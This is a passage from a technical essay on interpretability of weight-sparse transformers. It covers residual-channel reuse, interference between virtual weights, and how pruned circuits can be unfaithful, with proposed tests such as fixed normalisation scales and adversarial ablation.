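Gao and colleagues concluded that the layer-3 write was redundant, so they deleted it from their description of the circuit and scaled up the layer-2 write to compensate. They warn that this operation can hide superposition if used freely. Their pruning algorithm can't perform it, and they applied it by hand to only two nodes.

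The last column of the constructed example shows how a simplified circuit can pass every test on a task and still fail on other text. If no prompt in the task has any indentation, deleting layer 3 and doubling layer 2 always gives the right sum, and a researcher would call layer 2 a depth counter. On indented code the same circuit is badly wrong, because layer 3 was also cancelling the indentation. The replacement test guards against this by measuring loss on all the training text.

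Normalisation can also rescale the nodes' contributions without anyone intending it. Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the correct token, for a total of 4, and the stream's typical size is 2. Normalisation divides the total by the typical size, giving 2. If pruning keeps four of the nodes and the stream's typical size falls to 0.2, the total is 0.4 and the normalised value is still 2, so the four nodes seem to contribute as much as all 40 did.

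In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested for this on sparse models trained on simple stories. Pruning shrank the final stream, so the last normalisation enlarged what was left. Drori then fixed every normalisation scale at its value in the intact model and pruned again, and the circuits became much larger at the same loss. This suggests that the original models spread some effects over many small writes. The result doesn't show superposition, because the additional nodes could all be amplifiers like layer 3.

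### Channels that change their role with depth

None of these tests covers channel 1249 after layer 4 has read it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some parts of a transformer clear information from its memory once later layers no longer need it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a dense model with four layers and 512 residual channels. To follow a head's output b through the stream, they measured how much of it is present in the stream's later state a:

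PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖².

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 until the third layer's attention block, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the direction opposite to the first-layer head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it in the median case.

To test whether the six later heads were responding to the earlier output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from what the heads read but left it in the residual stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the later heads had mostly been reading the earlier output and writing its negative.

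But reuse also requires the network to write a different feature in the same place after clearing the first one, and Janiak and colleagues did not look for this. They found clearing in only one head of one dense model.

Their result does show that the final residual stream is an unreliable guide to what an earlier layer's write contributed. Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates a head's effect on the prediction by assuming that later layers don't change its output. By this measure, the first-layer head helped predict "bottom" after "either on the top or on the". But feeding the head unrelated text didn't change its apparent contribution, so that contribution didn't depend on the sentence.

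A weight-sparse network could clear a channel with four weights. Its neurons use the GELU function, for which GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x. One neuron reads the channel with weight +1 and writes back −1 times its activity, while a second reads it with weight −1 and writes back +1 times its activity. Together they subtract the channel's value. However, normalisation rescales the value the neurons read, so the subtraction is exact at only one scale.

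An unused channel doesn't need clearing, though, so a network with spare channels would gain little from clearing and reusing one. The dead channels in Gao and colleagues' models suggest some spare capacity, but don't show how much.

Lin and colleagues labelled every residual channel separately at each layer, so anyone can start looking for channels that change role. If a channel's label changes from "opening bracket" in layer 2 to "import statement" in layer 6, the channel may have changed role, or a language model may have described similar examples in different words.

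### Dictionaries for weight-sparse models

One could search for features without starting from single channels by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of a weight-sparse model and looking at the direction it learns for each feature. If channels are features, each direction should have one large entry. For a direction d of length 1, 1/Σdᵢ⁴ estimates how many channels the direction uses. It equals 1 for a single channel and 4 for an even spread over four.

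No one seems to have published such a dictionary. The closest work is the set of *bridges* that Gao and colleagues trained between a sparse model and a dense one. They point out that each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. But they use these channels to explain the dense model and assume that the channels are good features.

The type of dictionary affects how well it can separate the meanings of a channel reused across layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* trains one autoencoder on all layers, treating the stream at each layer as a separate example. If channel 1249 meant depth in layer 3 and something else in layer 7, both features would have the same direction, and this autoencoder could easily merge them. A *crosscoder*, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reads several layers together and learns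 a separate direction for each feature at each layer. It could represent the two meanings as separate features, one using channel 1249 in layer 3 and the other using it in layer 7.

A dictionary's findings would still need to be checked by ablation. Shi and colleagues review mathematical results showing that dictionaries, including crosscoders, can reconstruct activity well without finding the true features. One could first try the method on a model whose features are largely known, such as the activation-sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues built partly for such comparisons.

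### A procedure for any channel

Together, these tests form a procedure for checking a single residual channel. The normalisation scales should stay at their intact-model values throughout, so that rescaling can't compensate for what is missing.

1. List everything that writes to the channel or reads from it, layer by layer, including the token embeddings. Rank the writers by how much they contribute on a broad sample of text.
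2. Record the channel after every block and read examples from its whole range at each depth. For each large write b, compute Σab / Σb² over all tokens, where a is the channel's value at a later depth. This is the projection ratio for a single channel. A result near 1 suggests that the write persists, a result near 0 that later layers clear it, and a result well above 1 that they amplify it.
3. For each pair of large writers, fit the later write as a linear function of the earlier one on some of the text, and test the replacement on the rest. Compare its cost with the cost of setting the later write to zero and of freezing it at its mean. Then read the tokens where the replacement does the most damage. If they have a topic in common that is unrelated to the channel's main role, the later write probably has a second role.
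4. Freeze the channel at its mean for the readers in one layer at a time, and compare which predictions change. The network reuses the channel across depth if unrelated inputs drive it at two depths and the readers there affect unrelated predictions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test for single weights can help here, since each reader's connection to the channel is one weight.
5. Look for other channels that carry the same feature, and freeze them one at a time and then together. If freezing any one does little damage and freezing all of them does a lot, they back each other up. If each does part of the damage, the network has probably spread the feature over them. Then check what else those channels carry, because a feature that has several channels to itself takes up more room than it needs, which is the opposite of superposition.

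## Checking indirect connections between units

A limit on L0 doesn't directly limit virtual weights, the indirect connections that run through the residual stream. Between an earlier neuron *a* and a later neuron *b*, the virtual weight is

V_ab = Σ_c O_ac I_cb,

where O_ac is the weight with which *a* writes to channel *c*, and I_cb is the weight with which *b* reads it. Only channels that both neurons use contribute to the sum.

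### Counting a neuron's partners

Suppose a model has 2,048 residual channels and 8,192 neurons in each layer, and each neuron reads four channels and writes to four, all chosen at random. A layer then has 32,768 input weights, an average of 16 per channel. A neuron's four output weights connect it to about 64 neurons in each later layer, or about 448 across seven later layers.

| Between two layers of neurons | Sparse example | Dense network of the same size |
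|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights (outputs of one layer, inputs of the other) | 65,536 | 33.6 million |
| Partners of each neuron in the later layer | about 64 | 8,192 |
| Nonzero virtual weights | about 524,000 | 67.1 million |
| Channels contributing to each virtual weight | nearly always 1 | 2,048 |

The sparse network has 512 times fewer weights than the dense one, but only 128 times fewer virtual weights.

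Training does not wire neurons at random, and the wiring pattern greatly affects how many partners a neuron has. If half the channels are dead, each live channel has 32 readers and a neuron has about 128 partners. If a tenth of the channels receive half of all reads and writes, a neuron has about 178 partners on average. But if the same 16 neurons read all four of a neuron's channels, that neuron has only 16 partners. Gao and colleagues released their models' weights, so anyone could find the actual number by multiplying the weight matrices, but no one seems to have published the result.

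The network can't set these virtual weights separately. If 16 neurons write to a channel and 16 read it, 32 weights determine 256 virtual weights. Suppose neuron A should affect only neuron B, and neuron C should affect only neuron D, but all four use the same channel. Then A also affects D, and C also affects B. A's effect on D does no harm if A is never active in the contexts where D matters. Otherwise the network has to cancel the effect through another channel, which takes more weights.

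### Interference weights in a toy model

The connections from A to D and from C to B are interference weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies them in a network that compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The virtual weights between the features are U = WᵀW. Each output should copy one input, so ideally U would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the six off-diagonal entries are all −0.5, so all six are interference weights. Olah and colleagues put 100 features into 20 dimensions, so 9,900 of the 10,000 virtual weights should ideally be zero.

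One definition of interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its value in the ideal, larger network. Another counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss. Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a large model.

Two copies of the toy model, trained from different random seeds, both had clearly positive real weights, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This comparison is harder in a real network, because neuron 500 in one model doesn't correspond to neuron 500 in another. It works best for connections between tokens and predictions, because the tokens and predictions are the same in every model.

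In a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated function to compute, the real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't remove the interference. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat these findings like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later ranked the 128 × 128 virtual weights of such a toy model by importance. Removing the lowest-ranked weights brought the loss below that of the intact model, so some of them were harmful.

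A large model also showed signs of interference. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that are never active together across millions of tokens. But the study did not measure whether these weights affect the loss.

### Every virtual weight in a one-layer model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports that measurement for a transformer small enough to write out completely. The model has one layer, 256 residual channels, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Because it has no normalisation, each virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices.

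The MLP neurons were probably polysemantic, so Turner and colleagues replaced them with a *transcoder*, a separate network that approximates the MLP block using 4,096 features. They added the transcoder's errors back as a correction, then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and predictions. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

| From | To | Path | Virtual weights (millions) |
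|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Predicted tokens | Direct | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Direct | 21.0 |
| Features | Predicted tokens | Direct | 16.8 |
| Tokens and positions | Predicted tokens | Values of the four heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Values of the four heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | Queries and keys of the four heads | 104.9 |

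They scored each weight in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, p is the model's probability for each token, and E is the average over the training text. If the weight leads directly to token *j*, this becomes ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)], where s is the activity of the weight's source. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the model gives token *j* a probability near zero whenever the source is active.

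*Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when one removes the weight. For a weight that leads directly to token *j*, it is

helpfulness(w) = E[log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·1(j = t)],

where t is the correct next token and 1(j = t) is 1 if that token is *j* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a token that the model gives a probability of 10%. If that token comes next, removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.93 nats. If another token comes next, removing it lowers the loss by about 0.07 nats. The weight is thus helpful on average only if its token comes next more than about 6.5% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.045 in either case, so effectiveness can't distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones.

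The clearest interference weight appeared when the model completed the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The current token was "IN" and the correct next token was "E". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only increase the loss. The weight does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions" enough to make it implausible. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

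This example is convincing because both ends of the connection are tokens, so a poorly chosen set of features can't explain it. That explanation could apply to a connection between two features.

Large virtual weights can be helpful or misleading. The largest weights for a Chinese text feature were helpful, connecting it to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature that responds to line breaks in code, the largest inputs came from token positions, but the direct path and the attention path carried nearly opposite position signals, so their sum was roughly constant. Looking at only one path would have wrongly suggested that the feature depended on position.

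### How much of the small model is interference?

Turner and colleagues next removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats per token, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the same number of weights by size instead raised the loss much more. Performance collapsed when they kept only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the original model has parameters.

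The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, effectiveness did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones.

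In the same sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. The 47.6% is weak evidence of usefulness, because noise alone would make half of the weights that had an effect, or about 44% of the sample, look helpful. However, Turner and colleagues also counted the weights whose helpfulness was statistically significant, and these still made up tens of percent. That means tens of millions of helpful virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million original parameters.

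Many of the virtual weights have tiny effects. About 2.4% of them account for 90% of the total benefit in the sample, but that share would still be 8 million weights in the full model, nearly three times the number of parameters.

I don't think this shows that the model has tens of millions of separate rules. Virtual weights that share channels depend on one another, and one rule can require many virtual weights. For example, the rule "tokens that end a word make tokens that begin a word more likely" would need a virtual weight for every such pair of tokens. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units, such as groups of tokens with the same part of speech, would make the model look sparser, and they doubt that better filtering of the current weights would help much.

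### How few inputs does a dense neuron need?

Another way to look for unimportant connections is to start from a neuron and ask how many earlier units one needs to predict its activity. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, did this for four sizes of GPT-2 and for Qwen2.5-0.5B, all dense models. They scored each earlier neuron or attention output *s* for each later neuron *i* by

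relevance = V_si² × Var(ĉ_s),

where ĉ_s is the activity of *s* after normalisation. A connection scores highly if its virtual weight is large and its source varies a lot. They kept the inputs with the highest scores, froze the others at their averages, and checked whether the result still predicted when the neuron was active.

With 5% of the inputs, AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was above 0.9 in most layers. Randomly chosen inputs gave only 0.7 to 0.86 in the models' middle layers, even with 25% of them. Knittel and Pfister also tested the selections in all layers at once, so that errors could accumulate. In that test, choosing inputs separately for each neuron worked better than keeping the most variable units until the share kept fell to 5–10% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and 15–25% in Qwen.

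This fits with the finding that most virtual weights in the one-layer model have little effect, but a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has about 43,000 earlier units, so 5% is still roughly 2,100 inputs. In the constructed sparse network, a neuron in the eighth layer has about 448 earlier neurons as partners, before counting attention. Weight sparsity can therefore guarantee fewer inputs than this method finds in a dense model.

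The method would also tend to miss context-dependent reuse. Suppose one input has activity 1 on a tenth of all tokens, and another has activity 10 on one token in 10,000. With equal virtual weights, the first scores nine times as high, although the second matters much more when it is active. Dropping the second input would barely change accuracy averaged over all tokens. Knittel and Pfister note that their test shows which inputs are sufficient, not which are necessary.

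### Sparse weights with dense effects

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approach the problem from the other direction. They take a dense weight matrix W from a trained model and look for two sparse matrices whose product is close to it:

W ≈ AB, so that W_pq ≈ Σ_i A_pi B_iq.

Each index *i* is a new unit that reads a few of the matrix's inputs and writes to a few of its outputs. The sum is the same as the one for virtual weights, with the new units in place of the channels. Yan and colleagues choose A and B, with a limit on their nonzero entries, to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text.

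They first replaced one MLP matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The replacement had half as many nonzero entries as the original and, with a sample of 16,384 tokens, raised the loss by only 0.0009 nats. Transcoders needed about 2 million tokens of training to reach a similar loss. The new units also gave small circuits. On a task that requires a number larger than one in the prompt, a version with a quarter of the entries needed 12,303 edges to keep its full score, while a transcoder needed 184,320. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this sparser version raised the model's loss by 0.008 nats, while the transcoder raised it by 0.0005.

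Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the model. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries reduced the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A weight-sparse model they trained from scratch reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. However, the model trained from scratch had completed only 58% of its training schedule. About 32% of the weights were nonzero in both models, far more than the 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

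When judging sparse networks, the density of the product matters more than these comparisons. In the version with a quarter of the entries, an average unit reads 576 of the 3,072 inputs and writes to 192 of the 768 outputs. An average entry of AB is a sum over about 36 units, so almost no entries of AB are zero. Although the L0 has fallen by 75%, nearly every input still affects nearly every output, so sparse matrices can hide dense connections, at least at this moderate level of sparsity.

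One response is to make the virtual weights themselves sparse. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes an early attempt with the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The method trains features for each layer together with an on/off mask for every virtual weight between them, and penalises connections that stay on. Many features and connections made sense, but reconstruction was poor and many features died. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", was still connected to 169 earlier features, most of which responded to "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature would have been enough, so the number of connections also depends on how finely the method divides the features.

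### The missing measurement for weight-sparse networks

Some of Turner and colleagues' conclusions should hold for weight-sparse networks too. Virtual weights still share channels, so training can't remove every unwanted one separately. The size of a virtual weight is still an unreliable guide to its importance, because its source and target may never matter in the same context.

The percentages from the dense model don't carry over to the constructed sparse network. In a dense model, every pair of units has a virtual weight, so many useless ones can be removed. In the sparse network, more than 99% of the virtual weights between neurons are already zero. The rest could be mostly useful, or they could include a larger share of interference because several connections share each channel.

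Finding out would require measuring the effectiveness and helpfulness of the nonzero virtual weights in a weight-sparse model and comparing them with those of a dense model with the same loss. No one appears to have published this comparison. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's ablations of single weights come closest, but removing one input weight cuts off every earlier neuron that writes to the channel it reads from. In the constructed network, this removes 16 virtual weights for each earlier layer at once, so a few helpful ones could outweigh several harmful ones.

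One would instead multiply the earlier neuron's activity by the virtual weight and subtract the result from the later neuron's input, leaving the channel unchanged for every other unit that reads from it. In Gao and colleagues' models, a virtual weight has a fixed strength only if one keeps the normalisation scale and the set of values that pass the activation limit the same as in the intact model.

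An eight-layer version of the constructed network would have about 15 million virtual weights between neurons, compared with 1.9 billion in a dense one. Testing all of them would take a lot of compute, but a random sample would be enough to estimate what share is harmful. The test should also remove some weights in groups, because the effects of removing them one at a time may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Yan and colleagues tested pairs of units that feed the same MLP layer and found that moderate interactions were common.

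Harmful virtual weights would be evidence that unrelated features share channels, but a network without them could still reuse units in different contexts, because such reuse causes little interference. To detect it, one would have to calculate effectiveness separately for each type of context. A neuron that affects one set of partners inside strings and another inside function definitions is a good candidate for ablation in each context.

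## Checking that a unit keeps its role outside the pruned circuit

Several of the cleanest units described so far, including the quote detector and the bracket counter, come from pruned circuits, and pruning can make a reused unit look clean. Suppose a neuron marks double quotes inside strings and default values inside function definitions, with separate inputs and readers for each role. Pruning the network on a string-closing task freezes the inputs and readers for the second role, so in the pruned circuit the neuron responds only to quotes. The task's prompts contain no function definitions, so removing the second role doesn't raise the loss.

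Pruning can also mislead readers about a unit's role on the task's own prompts. A unit's activity depends on its inputs, so if the circuit leaves out most of them, the unit may behave in the circuit in ways it never does in the full network.

### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a short piece of Python. In one, the model must predict from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it. For each task, they look for the smallest set of nodes that achieves a loss of 0.15 nats, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

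Their method gives every node a number between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive numbers stay active, and the method freezes all others at their averages at every token of every prompt. It then adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept),

where λ sets the price of a node. A switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Afterwards it finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target loss, and fits a scale and a shift to the final scores, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. An automatic tuner runs this search 256 times for each combination of model and task, with different settings.

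At any given target loss, dense circuits have 16 times as many edges as sparse ones. Counting edges favours sparse models, however. A dense circuit in which 20 channels all feed 20 neurons has 400 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same number of units has only 40 if each neuron takes input from two channels. The 16-fold difference is good evidence that sparse circuits are easier to trace, but it doesn't mean they use 16 times fewer units.

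Gao and colleagues also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapses, so the full network depends on at least part of the circuit. But they remove all of the circuit's nodes at once, and losing a few essential ones would be enough to cause a collapse, so the result doesn't establish that each node does the same thing in the full network as in the circuit. It also isn't evidence against reuse, since a unit with three roles can be as necessary for the task as a unit with one.

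A circuit can also do much better on one of these tests than on the other. In the activation-sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues, 11 neurons alone reproduce 95% of the full model's probability for "eat" after a sentence about a hungry character. Without those 11, the model still gives "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so neurons outside the circuit must support the same prediction.

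### Drori's replication

In February 2026, Drori repeated the pruning experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories. One model was dense, and in the other three, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The second, the name-and-pronoun task, used sentences with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the correct pronoun matches the first name. In the third, the model chose between a full stop and a question mark.

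Drori mostly reproduced the main result. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the difference can't be explained by sparse models using fewer edges. The circuits also looked interpretable.

Drori usually got smaller circuits by setting the pruned nodes to zero (zero ablation) than by setting them to their mean (mean ablation), and so used zero ablation from then on. A commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found the opposite. In hindsight, Drori thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, which work the way the full model does. But those circuits need about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, compared with about 10 for zero ablation. Drori found the later problems in zero-ablated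 circuits, so we can't use them to estimate how common such problems are in Gao and colleagues' circuits.

The first problem appeared when Drori changed the pronoun task into a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability above 95%.

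The full model has no reason to have learned this rule, but a search over subsets of its nodes can still produce it. Suppose one node adds 6 to the score of "is" after male names and another subtracts 6, so they cancel out. If pruning keeps only the first, the circuit predicts "is" after male names, though the full model never does. The search also has about 10⁹⁸ ways to choose 30 nodes from one of Drori's models, if that model has 1,024 residual channels, attention blocks of the same width and MLP blocks four times as wide. The prompts use ten names, so the chosen nodes need to get only ten cases right.

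Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needs three times as many nodes as the real one. This suggests pruning for a nonsense version of every task as a control. If the real circuit isn't clearly smaller, its size is no evidence that the model contains it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a weaker control, comparing each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Every circuit beat all of its random sets, but Drori's nonsense circuit would probably do so too, because it was found by a search rather than chosen at random.

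The second problem was a missing attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pronoun circuit includes this head's value channels but none of its queries or keys, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because those value channels are strongly active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Anyone who studied only the circuit would conclude that the head averages over the whole sentence. Mean ablation wouldn't prevent this, since freezing all the queries and keys at their means also gives every token the same score.

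Third, Drori found nodes whose activity had a different meaning in the pruned model:

| Node | Task | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | Name and pronoun | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 | Name and pronoun | Positive if the first name is female, negative if it is male | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first name |
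| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 | Question mark | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last token, doesn't indicate whether the sentence is a question |

The first node may still play its role in the full model. If it is near zero on male names in the pruned model and on female names in the full one, its activity on names has only shifted by a constant, and it distinguishes the genders in both models. Pruning could have caused this shift by removing an input that adds the same amount for every name. The other two nodes can't be doing what the circuit needs them to do in the full model.

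### Circuits that fail on new prompts

Drori's last test used the name-and-pronoun task. The two names had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so two rules gave the right pronoun, either matching the first name's gender or choosing the opposite of the second name's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model with 3,072 channels gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use the first rule.

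Drori pruned this model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the wrong rule.

The problem arises partly because the prompts don't distinguish the two rules. Adding same-gender prompts would fix this case, but researchers don't always know which variations to include. The wrong rule may also be a real but minor part of the full model, which would help explain why the model does worse on same-gender prompts. If so, the circuit makes a small part of the computation look like all of it.

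The runs also show that one task can have several circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this *non-uniqueness*, and considers it strong when two circuits both preserve performance but share few edges. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compare circuits from a dense transformer and one with 75% of its weights at zero, both trained to choose the next step in short logic proofs. The overlap in groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap in attention heads looked much higher, but it fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. A node missing from one circuit may therefore still matter for the task.

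### How normalisation and rescaling help small circuits

As the residual-stream tests showed, the final normalisation enlarges what pruning leaves of the stream, which helps very small circuits succeed.

Suppose a circuit favours the right answer over the wrong one by a logit difference of only 0.2, which gives the right answer a probability of 55% and a loss of 0.60. If normalisation makes the difference ten times larger, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, which meets the target of 0.15 even though the circuit has no more information than before.

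Fixing the normalisation scales at their full-model values made Drori's circuits larger but didn't reliably make them behave like the full model. The new circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori found this surprising and warned that it could be luck, because all 100 runs for a given model and task used the same tuned settings.

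Gao and colleagues' method has a second source of amplification. It fits a scale to the final scores, and this scale can turn a difference of 0.2 into 2, just as normalisation can. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general. A stricter test would hold the normalisation scales fixed and leave out the fitted scale.

### What Gao and colleagues' circuits do and do not satisfy

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. This seems right. Some evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, so the other nodes keep their normal inputs. But the 16-fold result does depend on pruning, and Drori suggests checking whether it holds with a better algorithm.

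Developing a better algorithm requires a better measure of faithfulness. Drori tried counting how many of the full model's 20 most important nodes appeared in each circuit, and all the circuits examined scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had dense activity with no obvious meaning, and Drori suspects they only keep other activity in its normal range, much as a bias would.

Causal scrubbing requires that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. It also requires that any node outside the circuit be replaceable with a value it took on some other training text. Gao and colleagues found in early tests that this second requirement alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and their circuits don't consistently meet the full standard.

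The choice of replacement matters because each one removes different information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the first four methods in this table:

| Ablation | What happens to a node outside the circuit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Its activity becomes 0 | Zero may be an unusual value for that node |
| Mean | Its activity becomes its average over a set of texts | The average may be a value that the node never takes |
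| Resample | It takes its activity from another input | If the two inputs are too similar, shared information survives |
| Optimal | It takes the constant value that gives the lowest loss | The constant may help the circuit |
| Random | The experimenter removes a random selection of outside nodes, wholly or in part | Random selections may miss the harmful combinations |
| Adversarial | An optimiser chooses which outside nodes to remove so as to raise the loss | It may exploit noise |

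Zero ablation can make a group of nodes look more important than it is. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that retained high accuracy when all other heads were set to zero. But removing the set did much less damage than removing a competing circuit. Zeroing the other heads may have removed interference, or those heads may have been able to do the same job as the set.

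Gao and colleagues argue for mean ablation over resampling between closely matched prompts. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. If an outside node takes its activity from the other prompt, it still carries the right name, so the circuit can leave out the nodes that copy the name. Mean ablation removes that information and forces the circuit to include them. This is a good argument against paired resampling, but causal scrubbing draws replacement values from all the training data, which avoids this problem.

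They also argue that unusual activity should harm performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make circuits look too small. That is plausible for a random choice of nodes, but pruning is a search, and a good search may find a choice that helps by accident even if only one in a million does. Drori's nonsense task shows that this can happen, at least with zero ablation. The removal test would reject that circuit because the full model can't do the nonsense task, but the test is less effective when a circuit for a real task mixes essential nodes with accidental ones.

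### Ablating against an adversary

A commenter on Drori's post suggested ablating random or adversarial subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. If a circuit works only because pruning removed both members of a cancelling pair, restoring only one will break it. The commenter added that this test would remove the need to fix the normalisation scales.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the idea on the dense model whose weight matrices they had split into simple parts. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They looked for circuits of parts that preserve this prediction, then measured the probability of "her" while removing the other parts in three ways.

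| How they found the circuit | Parts | All others removed | Others removed at random | Others removed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By removing all other parts | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts don't suppress the rest of the network's pathways to other words, so the adversary can defeat them by choosing which of those pathways to leave in place. They look like a complete explanation because some carry the information that the princess is female, and the others detect the verb and promote a pronoun. Random removal was not enough to prevent this failure, since a 14-part circuit found with random removal alone also fell below 0.0005.

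The small circuit also predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does. The usual faithfulness score, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m measures performance, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score well above 1 should arouse suspicion, because it means that the circuit leaves out something that holds the answer back in the full model.

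Bushnaq and colleagues also show that removing everything outside a circuit can hide the importance of a part inside it. Their model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". Ablating certain outputs of the layer-1 attention block in the full model lowers this to 0.015. Ablating the same outputs in the circuit, with all outside parts removed, leaves the probability near 1. If an adversary instead chooses which outside parts to remove, the same ablation lowers the probability to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the full model.

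Bushnaq and colleagues think these results cast some doubt on circuits found by most other methods. But the evidence comes from a few prompts in one dense model, and their parts differ from Gao and colleagues' nodes. An adversary can also break a faithful circuit by exploiting interference in connections that the task doesn't use. The commenter suggests making the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't fit the noise in each prompt. Even then, failure could mean that the circuit is incomplete or that the network has a lot of interference. No one appears to have published adversarial tests of circuits in weight-sparse transformers, where fewer connections might leave an adversary less to exploit.

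### Unfaithful circuits and superposition

If a node changes its meaning under pruning, the circuit is unfaithful, but the change alone doesn't show superposition. Suppose a node receives +1 from one input and −1 from another whenever the first name in a sentence is female. In the full model the two inputs cancel, so the node carries no information about gender. If pruning removes the second input, the node becomes a gender detector. It never had that role in the full model, so the change isn't evidence that the node has two roles there. Drori's node 244 could work this way.

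A faithful circuit can also fail to show that a unit is reused in other contexts. The neuron that marks both double quotes and default values might behave identically in the full and pruned models on every string-closing prompt and still mark default values in function definitions.

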